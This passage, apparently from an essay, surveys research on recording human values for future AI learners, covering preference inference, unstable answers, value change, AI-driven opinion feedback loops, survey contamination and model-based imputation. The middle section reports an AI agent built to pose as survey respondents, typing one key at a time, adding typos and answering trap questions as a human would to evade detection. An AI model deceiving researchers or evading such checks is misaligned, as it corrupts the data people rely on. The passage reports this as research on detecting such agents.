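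This suggests also recording people doing things whose purpose is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could assume that a server wants to win, which let them infer what the players believed about their own serves. Similarly, if an archive showed how Nadia plays card games for money, a learner could estimate how impulsive she is and use that to interpret her behaviour with the cake. But people may have different biases in different tasks, so someone who is patient at cards might still be impulsive around cake.

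### Evidence that nobody recorded on purpose

Deliberate records would matter less if a learner could infer people's preferences from the state of their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that starts work in a room with a vase in the middle. Alice tells it to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase. She has been walking around the room for some time and could easily have broken the vase if she didn't care about it. The robot can therefore infer from the unbroken vase that she wants it left intact.

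The algorithm considers how Alice could have acted before the robot arrived, and gives more weight to reward functions that make the present state of the room likely. In small simulated worlds, it steered the robot round the vase. It also inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and the robot picked more without being told to.

Houses, street plans and tools last for a long time without anyone interviewing their owners, which is good evidence that a learner will know more than what someone chose to write down. A locked biscuit tin on a high shelf in Nadia's kitchen would be better evidence about her than Tuesday's slice of cake.

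Still, the method needs information that the room doesn't contain. The researchers had to specify how the simulated world worked and which features of it might matter. The algorithm also needed a reasonable estimate of how long Alice had been there. If this estimate was far too long, the algorithm inferred from the two apples that she hardly cared about apples. In another test, a missing battery and a running toy train fitted a dislike of batteries almost as well as a wish to keep the train going.

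Other preferences leave no trace. When the algorithm was given Alice's starting position, and the vase was far from any route she would have taken, the fact that it was unbroken was no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. The algorithm also could not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because they did nothing to put it there.

An object's survival is most informative when people had many easy chances to disturb it. It is a poor guide to wishes that people could not act on and to disagreements that one side lost. If a statue stands in a square for fifty years, a learner can conclude that nobody managed to remove it, but would need a petition or a survey to find out how many neighbours wanted it gone.

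### When people change their answers

All of this assumes people have a settled preference to find. *Moral Change or Noise?* tested that assumption by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and patients shuffled so that people would not remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks.

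In one of the harder pairs, patient A had waited nine years and patient B seven. A would also be able to work longer hours, and had no violent crimes to B's two. But B had four children to A's two, and would gain fifteen years of life while A would gain ten. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, so carelessness can't fully explain the changes.

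The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature in each session. Some people relied on fewer features over time. They might have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence of what they think, or they might have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better evidence. The choices looked the same either way, so even five sessions of data could not show which answers an AI should follow.

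Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers divided participants at the median on two measures of consistency and trained a separate model on each person's answers. One type of model was wrong about 16 percentage points more often for people in the less consistent half on both measures than for people in the more consistent half on both. Because the groups were split at the median, this result can't show what share of people is unstable. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and two weeks is a short time to look for moral change.

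People who change their choices may not have changed their values. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes preferences between actions from preferences between values, such as putting equality before efficiency. A participant could switch between choosing patient A and patient B every day and still care about children and fair queues. The same paper cites evidence that in unfamiliar situations people form preferences as they make decisions, so their first few choices may differ from later ones. An archive built by asking each person an unfamiliar question only once will contain mostly first choices.

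Repeating a question reduces the noise. Suppose someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. The majority of three recorded answers will match their usual answer about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. This works only if the person's view stays the same. If it is changing, a majority would hide the change, so the archive should keep every answer with its date.

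### Answers made up on the spot

For some questions, people may have no usual answer to record. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, argued that many people have no real attitude to a policy issue and pick an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. His evidence came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, whose answers in one interview were only weakly related to their answers in the next.

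*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to reject the conclusion that only 20–30% of Americans had true attitudes. It allows for attitudes that produce different answers at different times. Someone torn between two considerations might answer yes in 1956 and no in 1958 because a different one was on their mind each time. A few yes-or-no answers can't distinguish that person from someone answering at random.

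A third explanation is that people construct their preferences when asked, an idea that *Moral Change or Noise?* takes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and others. On this view, a learner that knew the context could make sense of the answers, because they are not random. The archive would need the exact wording of the question, the options and their order, and what came just before. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research that found that order matters even when people describe their own values.

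The right explanation probably varies by question and by person, and an archive could help a learner find out which applies. Converse's is likely if someone answers a question differently each time and can give no reason, while Slovic's is likely if their answers change with the wording. American election researchers tried a suitable method in a 1987 pilot survey. After each multiple-choice question, they asked people what they had been thinking as they answered, and they repeated the interview about a month later.

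All this takes time that interviewers could spend on other questions. A survey with room for sixty questions could ask sixty different ones once each, or twenty of them three times each. The second survey would give a learner a much better idea of what people thought about those twenty subjects, but no answers on the other forty.

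## Why might present values be impossible to record later?

Postponing questions that don't fit into one survey could lose information about present values. Values change even without AI, and AI may change them further, so people may answer differently later. Later records may also contain many answers that no person gave, and researchers may be unable to tell which ones.

### Forty years of the same questions

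The World Values Survey has put many of the same questions to people around the world since 1981. Social scientists had long disagreed about whether trade, mass media and economic growth would make countries' values more alike. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) examined this using survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They converted 40 questions to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how far apart the averages were in each of the survey's seven rounds.

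Countries' answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. When interviewers first asked about obedience, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis called it important. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Someone who had only the latest figures would be unlikely to guess that obedience once had more support in Australia than in Pakistan.

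Most of the changes were much smaller. Across all 40 questions, the spread grew by about 0.004 per round, or roughly 0.024 over four decades, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even on the seven questions where countries diverged most, the growth came mainly in the first five rounds and then levelled off. But a measure of spread can miss change altogether. If every country had become more tolerant by the same amount, the spread would have stayed the same.

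How much is lost by waiting therefore depends on the question. For many of these 40 questions, an answer from 2050 might be a fair substitute for one from 2026. For the justifiability of homosexuality it probably would not be, and nobody in 1981 could have been sure which questions later answers could fairly substitute for earlier ones on.

### Changed minds and new generations

A country's average views can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. An archivist needs to know which is happening. If people mostly keep the views they formed when young, an interviewer in 2050 could still learn much about the present views of today's thirty-year-olds by asking them. If people keep revising their views, even the survivors' answers would be a poor guide to what they believe today.

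In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared the two accounts on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. They used panels from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. Suppose a man opposes legal marijuana in his first interview and supports it in his second. If he has changed his mind, his third answer should be closer to the second than to the first. If he has a settled view and the second answer was a temporary departure from it, the third is no more likely to resemble the second than the first. The overall pattern was complicated, but it fitted settled views somewhat better.

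*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes how far that result goes. It objects that the evidence for stability comes from short panel studies, and that longer ones have found changes in attitudes after major life transitions. It proposes a model in which early experience has a lasting effect but people can still change as adults, and tests it on six long-running panels.

The disagreement affects how long archivists can wait to interview people who are young now. If views are settled, they could wait several decades. Either way, almost all people who are eighty in 2026 will be dead by 2050, and the lost views would be the ones that differed most from those of the people still alive to interview.

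### Asking people what they used to think

A later interviewer could try to get round this by asking people what they used to think. Suppose someone asks Nadia, the reluctant cake-eater, in 2056 whether she thought in 2026 that an AI should be allowed to sign a consent form for a patient. She may have thought about the question for ten minutes at the time, and has had thirty years of hospital visits since. If she can't remember her view, she would naturally start from what she thinks now and adjust for how much she believes she has changed. Her answer would then mostly reflect her views in 2056, though she might sincerely believe she was remembering.

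The interviewer could not tell the difference without an answer from 2026 to compare it with. Kiley and Vaisey's comparison also depended on answers interviewers had written down at the time. If Nadia had changed her mind twice and ended where she began, a single interview at the end would probably not reveal either change.

Even an excellent memory might not establish what someone used to value. People in the kidney experiment sometimes contradicted their own answers, so a person may have several past answers to a hard question to remember. Nadia could still be a good source on what happened to her, such as an illness that first made her think about consent. A learner could use her account to interpret an old record, though it would be a weak substitute for one.

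### When the adviser learns from the people it advises

AI could make values change faster, or push them in directions they would not otherwise have taken. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which language models influenced people's opinions while helping them write, answering their searches, offering suggestions or talking with them. The influence can continue after people stop using the model. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI-suggested wording affects how people express themselves afterwards, and that working briefly with a language model can narrow the range of ideas they have afterwards. People's spoken language has also shifted since the release of ChatGPT.

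A change in people's wording does not necessarily show a change in their values, and Qiu and colleagues point out that influence need not be harmful or irreversible. Someone whom a chatbot has talked out of a factual mistake may have a better-informed opinion than before, and a learner trying to find out what people would want after reflection might prefer the new opinion. But knowing what the person thought beforehand and what the chatbot told them would help the learner judge whether the chatbot corrected them or merely wore them down.

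People also influence models, because developers train models on what people write and which answers they prefer. Qiu and colleagues propose that the two influences form a feedback loop, in which a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them with an air of authority, and then learns them again from people who are now surer of them. They hypothesize that the loop eventually leads a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

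They describe this first with a mathematical model. Imagine 100 people and one AI trying to estimate an unknown number, such as how many jobs a new law would cost. Each person regularly makes a slightly inaccurate measurement, so their private estimate slowly improves. They also consult the AI, which bases its answer on what everyone has told it. If *q* is how confident someone is and *p* is the part of that confidence that comes from their own measurements, then

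$$q_{\text{person}}^{\text{new}}=p_{\text{person}}+\lambda_2\,q_{\text{AI}},\qquad q_{\text{AI}}^{\text{new}}=p_{\text{AI}}+\lambda_1\sum_{\text{people}}q_{\text{person}}$$

where *λ₂* measures how far people trust the AI and *λ₁* how far the AI trusts each of them. The mistake is that each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion. They count themselves twice, report the result to the AI, and later count it again.

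This does lasting damage if old evidence gains weight each time it goes round the loop. With *N* participants including the AI, each trip multiplies its weight by (*N* − 1)*λ₁λ₂*. If trust is 0.05 in both directions, 100 people give 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so old evidence loses weight and new measurements correct the early errors. If trust is 0.2, the result is 4. Old evidence then quadruples in weight on every trip while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the group becomes very sure of an answer based largely on its first few mistakes. Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold is 1, above which the group has zero probability of ever settling on the truth.

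With millions of users, even a little trust would seem to put the result above 1. Qiu and colleagues reply that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, and that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than people's beliefs. It concerns a number with a right answer, so while it can show how a group might become confident for bad reasons, it can't show whether a shared moral view is mistaken.

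The model's most useful feature for record-keeping is that it gives each person two estimates, a private one that nobody else ever sees and one that mixes their own experience with views passed back from everybody else. A survey taken after the loop has been running would collect the mixed estimate. To separate the person's own experience from the rest, a learner would need to know how much each person had trusted the AI and what it had told them at each stage. Answers from before the loop began would be much closer to the private estimates.

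### From the model to real conversations

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language, using a small language model to play 100 people. The people's starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four subjects, including falling populations and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round, the same model played an authority that read all 100 opinions and issued a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four subjects, the group ended near one extreme or the other. On Ginsburg, for example, the opinions began in two opposed groups, and after 200 rounds almost all of them were at one end of the scale.

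These simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the subject. A real user can ask a friend, read a newspaper or lose interest. The simulation makes the mechanism easier to picture, but it's weak evidence about how real people behave.

The third part of the work uses WildChat, a collection of conversations between real people and ChatGPT models, logged by a website that gave people access to the models over about a year. After removing what looked like automated traffic, Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the logs and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts in users' messages tended to be. The score would be close to 1 if users raised many unrelated ideas and 0 if they all raised the same one. The main analysis covered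 the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. A clearer result is that the trend turned downwards at all three of the switches to a newer model version that the researchers could examine. A gradual social trend is unlikely to turn on exactly the days when the website switched versions, so the timing suggests that the new versions played a part.

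Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the result didn't come from different people joining the site. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after a new version, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as early and as partial support for their hypothesis, and they aren't sure why the drops occurred. Measured diversity can also fall without any change in what people believe or value, for example when a user stops asking a chatbot about religion and asks it about tax instead.

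The best test would be an experiment that randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot and followed them for years. AI companies are best placed to run one. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that AI is influencing some opinions, but too early to say that it is making them permanently more alike. The study was possible only because the logs recorded when each person wrote and which model answered. A researcher in 2050 who suspects that AI changed a society's values will need the same information about the 2020s.

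### Answers that no person gave

Even if nobody's values changed, a later survey could mislead a learner by including answers from invented people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. The agent starts with an invented person's age, education, income and home state, and keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It types one key at a time and makes plausible spelling mistakes.

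Researchers use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood's agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It also matched its apparent knowledge to the person it was playing, naming 95.5% of state capitals correctly as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who hadn't finished high school. As an invented 88-year-old woman, it reported having three children and spending no hours at their sports events, since they had grown up. A value learner that found her answers in an archive would have no obvious reason to exclude them.

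Westwood showed what an agent could do. To measure how many agents are taking surveys, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried twelve tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. Five of the tests caught many agents and almost no people. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of the online failures may have been people pasting in text, so the 41% can't be read as the share of agents. Amazon stopped taking new customers for Mechanical Turk at the end of July 2026.

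Some survey researchers think the danger has been exaggerated. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members' devices and past behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. A study funded by Prolific, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, supports their view. Its researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies as probably not written by a human, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that outsiders can't check this, because Prolific hasn't let them examine its detection tool.

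Zhang and colleagues also found a reason to expect agents to remain rare on the better platforms for now. An expert who knew all their tests built an agent that they never caught, but running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) don't find this very reassuring, because the cost of running agents has been falling quickly. They add that people who build agents can learn what to avoid from every published test.

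A few AI agents can badly damage a small survey. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a September 2025 online questionnaire for which researchers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had produced most of the responses.

### People who let AI put it into words

A more common problem may be real respondents who use AI to write their answers. *Generative AI meets open-ended survey responses* reports a 2024 survey of about 800 Prolific members, 34% of whom said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Their most common reason was wanting help expressing their thoughts. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of AI use in keystrokes and pasted text from 250 people in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI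 in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it.

An answer polished by AI may still express the person's view, but it loses some of what a learner could have used. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a comparison of AI-written answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans, whom the AI described in neutral, abstract terms. A learner that relied on the AI versions would underestimate how much Americans disliked one another.

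Contamination can change numerical results as well as tone. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After they removed the responses that failed their tests, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

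They could make this correction because they had recorded how each respondent typed, which was their most effective test. Detecting AI use is much harder with only the final text. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had AI agents imitate individual people from three old surveys, then tried to tell the imitations from the originals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing text detectors averaged 0.61. A new method reached 0.75 by looking across all of a respondent's answers for habits such as answering every optional question or never replying in just two words.

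Even the new method caught only 27.7% of the agents when set to misclassify 5% of real people as agents. In an archive of 900 people and 100 agents, it would remove about 28 agents and 45 people, and nearly 8% of the remaining respondents would still be artificial. Keeping only the submitted text therefore discards the best evidence that the respondents were human.

### The web as a record

Much of the evidence about what people value comes from outside surveys. Russell's idea of learning from the written record assumes that people wrote it, which was a safe assumption until recently. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform and weirdly cheerful* reports a study of English-language sites saved by the Internet Archive, in which the AI-written share was essentially zero before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

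Estimates of how much web content is now AI-generated differ because researchers count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) puts the share at about one in four pages in August 2026, including pages where AI had edited the text. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages in July, but many of the pages it examined are old. Among pages in Pew's data published since ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third, according to The Next Web (2026). The company Graphite estimates that the share of new articles has stayed at around half since early 2025, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

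A learner could not adjust for this by treating AI text as a random sample of human opinion. The study of archived sites found that AI-written texts were more positive than human ones and 33% more similar to one another. A learner that treated each page as one person's view would therefore overestimate how cheerful and united the public was.

### What people recorded before 2023, and what they can still record

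Anything reliably dated to before late 2022 almost certainly has a human author, which makes older surveys, letters and web pages useful as evidence of what people themselves wrote. Wang and colleagues chose surveys from 2017 to 2019 for their experiment because they could be sure that people had written the answers. Nobody can create more of this material, and its value depends on proof of its date, since an AI can now write a convincing diary dated 2015.

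Old records contain false answers too, because dishonest respondents were a problem for online polls before chatbots were, and they may still be a bigger one. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that 10% of respondents in a November 2024 poll of 11,114 American adults who had signed up online claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Mercer classed 1% of the poll's open-ended answers as probably AI-written, but may have missed subtler ones. Records from before 2023 also lack considered opinions about things people had not yet encountered, such as an AI that remembers years of private conversations.

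New records can still be reliably human if researchers choose the respondents instead of letting anyone sign up. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and polling, Courtney Kennedy explains that Pew picks home addresses at random and invites people by post. On survey sites that anyone can join, someone with five fake accounts might complete 200 surveys a day on each, at $1 a survey, and make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, at about $11 each, so cheating with AI would bring in at most $22 a month. Panel members could still ask a chatbot what to write, but nobody could fill the survey with invented people.

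For open-ended answers, Rilla and colleagues consider live supervised sessions the strongest verification. The participant answers aloud, for example on a video call, while a researcher records the answers. These sessions take far more staff time than an online form, and recording faces and voices puts privacy at risk. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that the people most likely to refuse strict identity checks include undocumented workers and political minorities, whom online surveys had made easier to reach.

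Checking identities can even make a survey worse. Mercer kept only respondents whose names and addresses matched a list of American voters. The share who said yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, a typical sign of a bogus respondent, rose from 7% to 12%. The check had removed many honest people who declined to give their names, and kept some dishonest ones who gave matching details that may have belonged to someone else.

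In-person interviews can establish who is answering, but they can't remove AI's influence on the answers. Someone interviewed in 2040 may have discussed every important decision of the past fifteen years with an AI. The interviewer can at least ask which AI systems she uses, what she uses them for, and whether they have ever changed her mind. Her replies can then be kept with the rest of the interview.

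## How much could be reconstructed from other records?

A missing answer matters only if a learner can't work it out from other records. If a model could estimate what Americans of 2026 thought about AI-signed consent forms from their answers to other questions, nobody would need to pay for a supervised interview on the subject. De Font-Reaulx claims that a learner can infer some human values from others, which suggests this might work. Researchers have tested the idea by hiding answers they already had and asking a model to predict them.

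### Filling gaps in a fifty-year survey

The General Social Survey has room for only a few of the questions that social scientists would like to repeat, and 60% of its questions were asked in only one year. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, built a model to fill the gaps. In the current version, they trained it on answers that 68,846 people gave to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021, after reducing every answer to positive or negative.

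1. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, turns the wording of a question into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Questions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Each respondent also gets a list of numbers. These start out random, and training adjusts them until people with similar patterns of answers have similar lists.
3. Each survey year gets a list in the same way.
4. Further layers combine the three lists and output the probability that this person would give a positive answer to this question in this year. A weighted average over respondents gives an estimate for the whole population.

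Suppose a man interviewed in 1985 disapproved of divorce, sex before marriage and sex education, but nobody asked him about same-sex marriage. The model assigns him numbers close to those of people interviewed in 2010 who had similar views. Many of them did answer that question, and the model uses their answers to estimate his.

Kim and Lee tested the model on three tasks, each time hiding about a tenth of the data. *Retrodiction* means estimating how people would have answered a question in a year when it was not asked. An *unasked question* has no available answers from any year.

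| Task | What the model could not see | AUC | Population estimates within five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped answers | Some people's answers to a question | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| Retrodiction | Everyone's answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| Unasked questions | Everyone's answers to a question in all years | 0.701 | 17.5% |

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen positive answer from the hidden data a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only whether the answers are in the right order. A model that gave every positive answer a probability of 0.9 and every negative answer 0.8 would have a perfect AUC, but it would estimate 85% support on a question that split people evenly. This is how a model can have a respectable AUC for unasked questions and still miss the population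 figure by more than five points about five times in six. Only 34.3% of its estimates were within ten points.

The difference between the last two rows is large, but a little human evidence closes much of it. When the training data contained a question in only one year, the model's estimates for other years were off by 5.1 points on average. *Matching-LLM* (2024) similarly found that, for several questions about trust in the United States and China, earlier human answers alone came close to the real averages. A learner interested in population averages would therefore gain more from a survey that asks sixty questions once than from one that asks twenty questions three times.

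### Same-sex marriage before 2006

Seven rounds of the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2018 included a question on whether homosexual couples should have the right to marry. Kim and Lee used their model to estimate the answers back to 1972. To check the estimates, they searched the Roper Center's archive of American polls and found 16 surveys from 1992 to 2015 with a matching question, mostly from years when the General Social Survey didn't include it. The model's estimates followed the gradual rise in support that those polls recorded.

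They also checked hundreds of other estimates against the archive. Even when the General Social Survey and another poll asked the same question in the same year, their results differed by 11.2 percentage points on average, perhaps because of who answered or small differences in wording. In years when the General Social Survey had not asked the question, the model's estimates differed from the other polls by 12.0 points, so the model was almost as close to those polls as a real survey would have been.

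No matching poll exists for the first twenty years of the same-sex marriage estimate, so nobody can check it for those years. Many Americans in 1975 had probably never thought about same-sex marriage, so the figure for that year may also describe an opinion that few people had formed.

The model had no answers about marriage from 1985, but it did have answers from people interviewed that year to many other questions, including their views on homosexuality. When Kim and Lee scrambled the respondents' identifying numbers, the AUC for retrodiction fell from 0.857 to 0.720. When they scrambled the years, it fell only to 0.849. So the model relies far more on the answers that a given year's respondents gave to other questions than on general information about the period. It could not estimate answers for 1955 in the same way, because the survey interviewed nobody that year.

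Other questions helped even when they weren't near-duplicates of the missing one. When Kim and Lee removed whole groups of related questions at once, 72.8% of the estimates were still within five points. For the marriage question, they removed the 50 questions whose answers were most closely correlated with it, and the AUC dropped only slightly. These results support de Font-Reaulx, at least for the kinds of attitudes that Americans have been answering survey questions about for fifty years.

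### Who comes out blurred

The model's predictions were worse for people with less education or income than for those with more, for racial minorities than for White respondents, and for independents than for strong partisans. The gaps were small. For example, the AUC was 0.028 higher for people with a graduate degree than for those who hadn't finished high school. Kim and Lee found a similar pattern with a method that uses no text, which suggests that the language model's training was not the main cause. The opinions of educated partisans may be easier to predict from one another.

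The model also made people within the same group too alike. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes the same problem in populations that language models simulate from short descriptions of people. The simulated parties were further apart than real ones and had less disagreement within them, and adding random noise to the answers didn't fix this. A learner that filled an archive with such answers would underestimate how many Democrats disagree with other Democrats. If its target is a norm that everyone affected can accept, these dissenters are among the people it most needs to know about.

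### Reconstructing one person

A target such as coherent extrapolated volition starts from models of individual minds, so population averages are not enough. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model could simulate a particular person. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered survey questions, played economic games for real money and repeated the tests two weeks later.

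In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received different information about each person and predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. The last column below shows each score divided by 79.5%, the share of answers that people repeated two weeks later.

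| What the model knew about the person | Answers it predicted correctly | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, such as age, race and party | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Giving everyone the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and knowing someone's age, race and party added about one percentage point, so the first row is less impressive than it looks. The interviews and surveys improved accuracy considerably more, and they contained partly different information. Interviews were more useful for predicting answers about work, religion and well-being, and surveys for predicting attitudes.

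A person's own consistency is not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. If she gives an unusual answer on the day of the retest, she will contradict herself, and a model that knew her usual answer would do better. But a score of 92% does not mean that the model has recovered 92% of the person, because Park and colleagues tested the model mostly on familiar survey questions, for which the most common answer is already a good guess.

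When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy in predicting answers to the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Twenty-five minutes of interview might therefore be enough for such predictions, but the deleted parts may contain reasons that a value learner needs for other purposes.

The simulations were much less accurate at predicting choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Simulations based on surveys and two-hour interviews about people's lives had an error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone did about as well, with an error of 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. A learner that needs revealed preferences therefore can't count on deriving them from stated ones.

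Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, ran a similar test on people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE). They gave a small language model either seven demographic facts about each person or about 175 of that person's survey answers, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 other questions. About 42% of the simulated answers would have had to change for the overall distribution to match the real one when the model had only demographics, compared with 28% when it had the survey answers.

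The remaining errors were systematic. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to after two years at 10% interest. The simulations based on demographics almost always gave the correct answer, €2,420, while many of the real people got it wrong or said they didn't know. The fuller simulations made a few more mistakes but still failed to reproduce most of the human ones, or the "don't know" answers. The simulations also avoided extremes when estimating how long someone would live. An archive reconstructed this way would contain people who are better at arithmetic, more moderate and surer of their opinions than the originals. It would also hide the non-attitudes that Converse worried about, since nobody in it would say they had no opinion.

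### Predicting answers before anyone gives them

A language model tested on old surveys may have read the results during training. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, avoided this problem by making predictions before the answers existed. They used a yearly survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. For each of 1,271 people who took part in 2025, they gave GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then predicted how each person would answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. They registered the predictions in July, before the new survey began, and compared them with the answers of 1,161 residents.

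The model's estimates put the questions in roughly the right order by average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Half of the estimates were within about six points on a 100-point scale, and 14 of the 22 were within ten. These results are much better than Kim and Lee's for new questions. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because Bafna and colleagues asked about everyday subjects, such as local shops and travel, only a year after the earlier answers.

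Some of the model's errors were large. It predicted that 64% of people had opened their windows in the past day, but only 37.5% had. It also predicted that residents walked a few times a week, when their average answer was closer to a few times a month. It was very good at predicting which questions would divide city residents from county residents, but it could not predict which would divide conservatives from liberals. The second failure matters less because the two groups hardly differed on these questions, and even two random halves of the real respondents gave quite different rankings of the questions. For a value learner, it is more worrying that the model could not reliably predict which questions people would disagree about most. It made the simulated residents agree with one another too much on nearly everything.

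### Good guesses can make bad data

A more accurate method of filling in missing answers can produce worse data, because it can misstate how many people hold each view. Suppose that 60% of the people who skipped a question about a policy support it. If a learner fills in "support" for all of them, it will be right 60% of the time, but the filled-in answers will show no opponents. If it instead fills in "support" for a random 60% of them and "oppose" for the rest, it will be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but the answers will show the correct split.

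In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) took a range of questions from American and German surveys, deleted half the answers to each, and filled the gaps using several methods, producing more than five million artificial answers. They then tested whether an analyst using the completed data would find the right relationship between people's opinions and their politics. If a method estimates its uncertainty correctly, its 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

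An established statistical method did this when the gaps were random or depended on people's known politics. It matches each person who skipped a question with similar people who answered, and uses one of their answers. The best language model reached 88–91% and took about fifteen minutes on a task that the statistical methods finished in a few seconds. Its results varied by subject and were among the worst in surveys about race and about gender and leadership. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that earlier studies favouring language models, including Kim and Lee's, judged them mainly on the accuracy of individual predictions.

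Every method had trouble when people's answers were missing because of what those answers would have been. If opponents of a policy are more likely to refuse an interview, the remaining answers make the policy look more popular than it is, and any method that learns from them will repeat the mistake. A language model can bring in outside knowledge, but the analyst can't check that knowledge against the missing answers. An archive's gaps are usually of this kind, since people who distrust researchers will be missing partly because of their distrust.

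### Models that have read only old text

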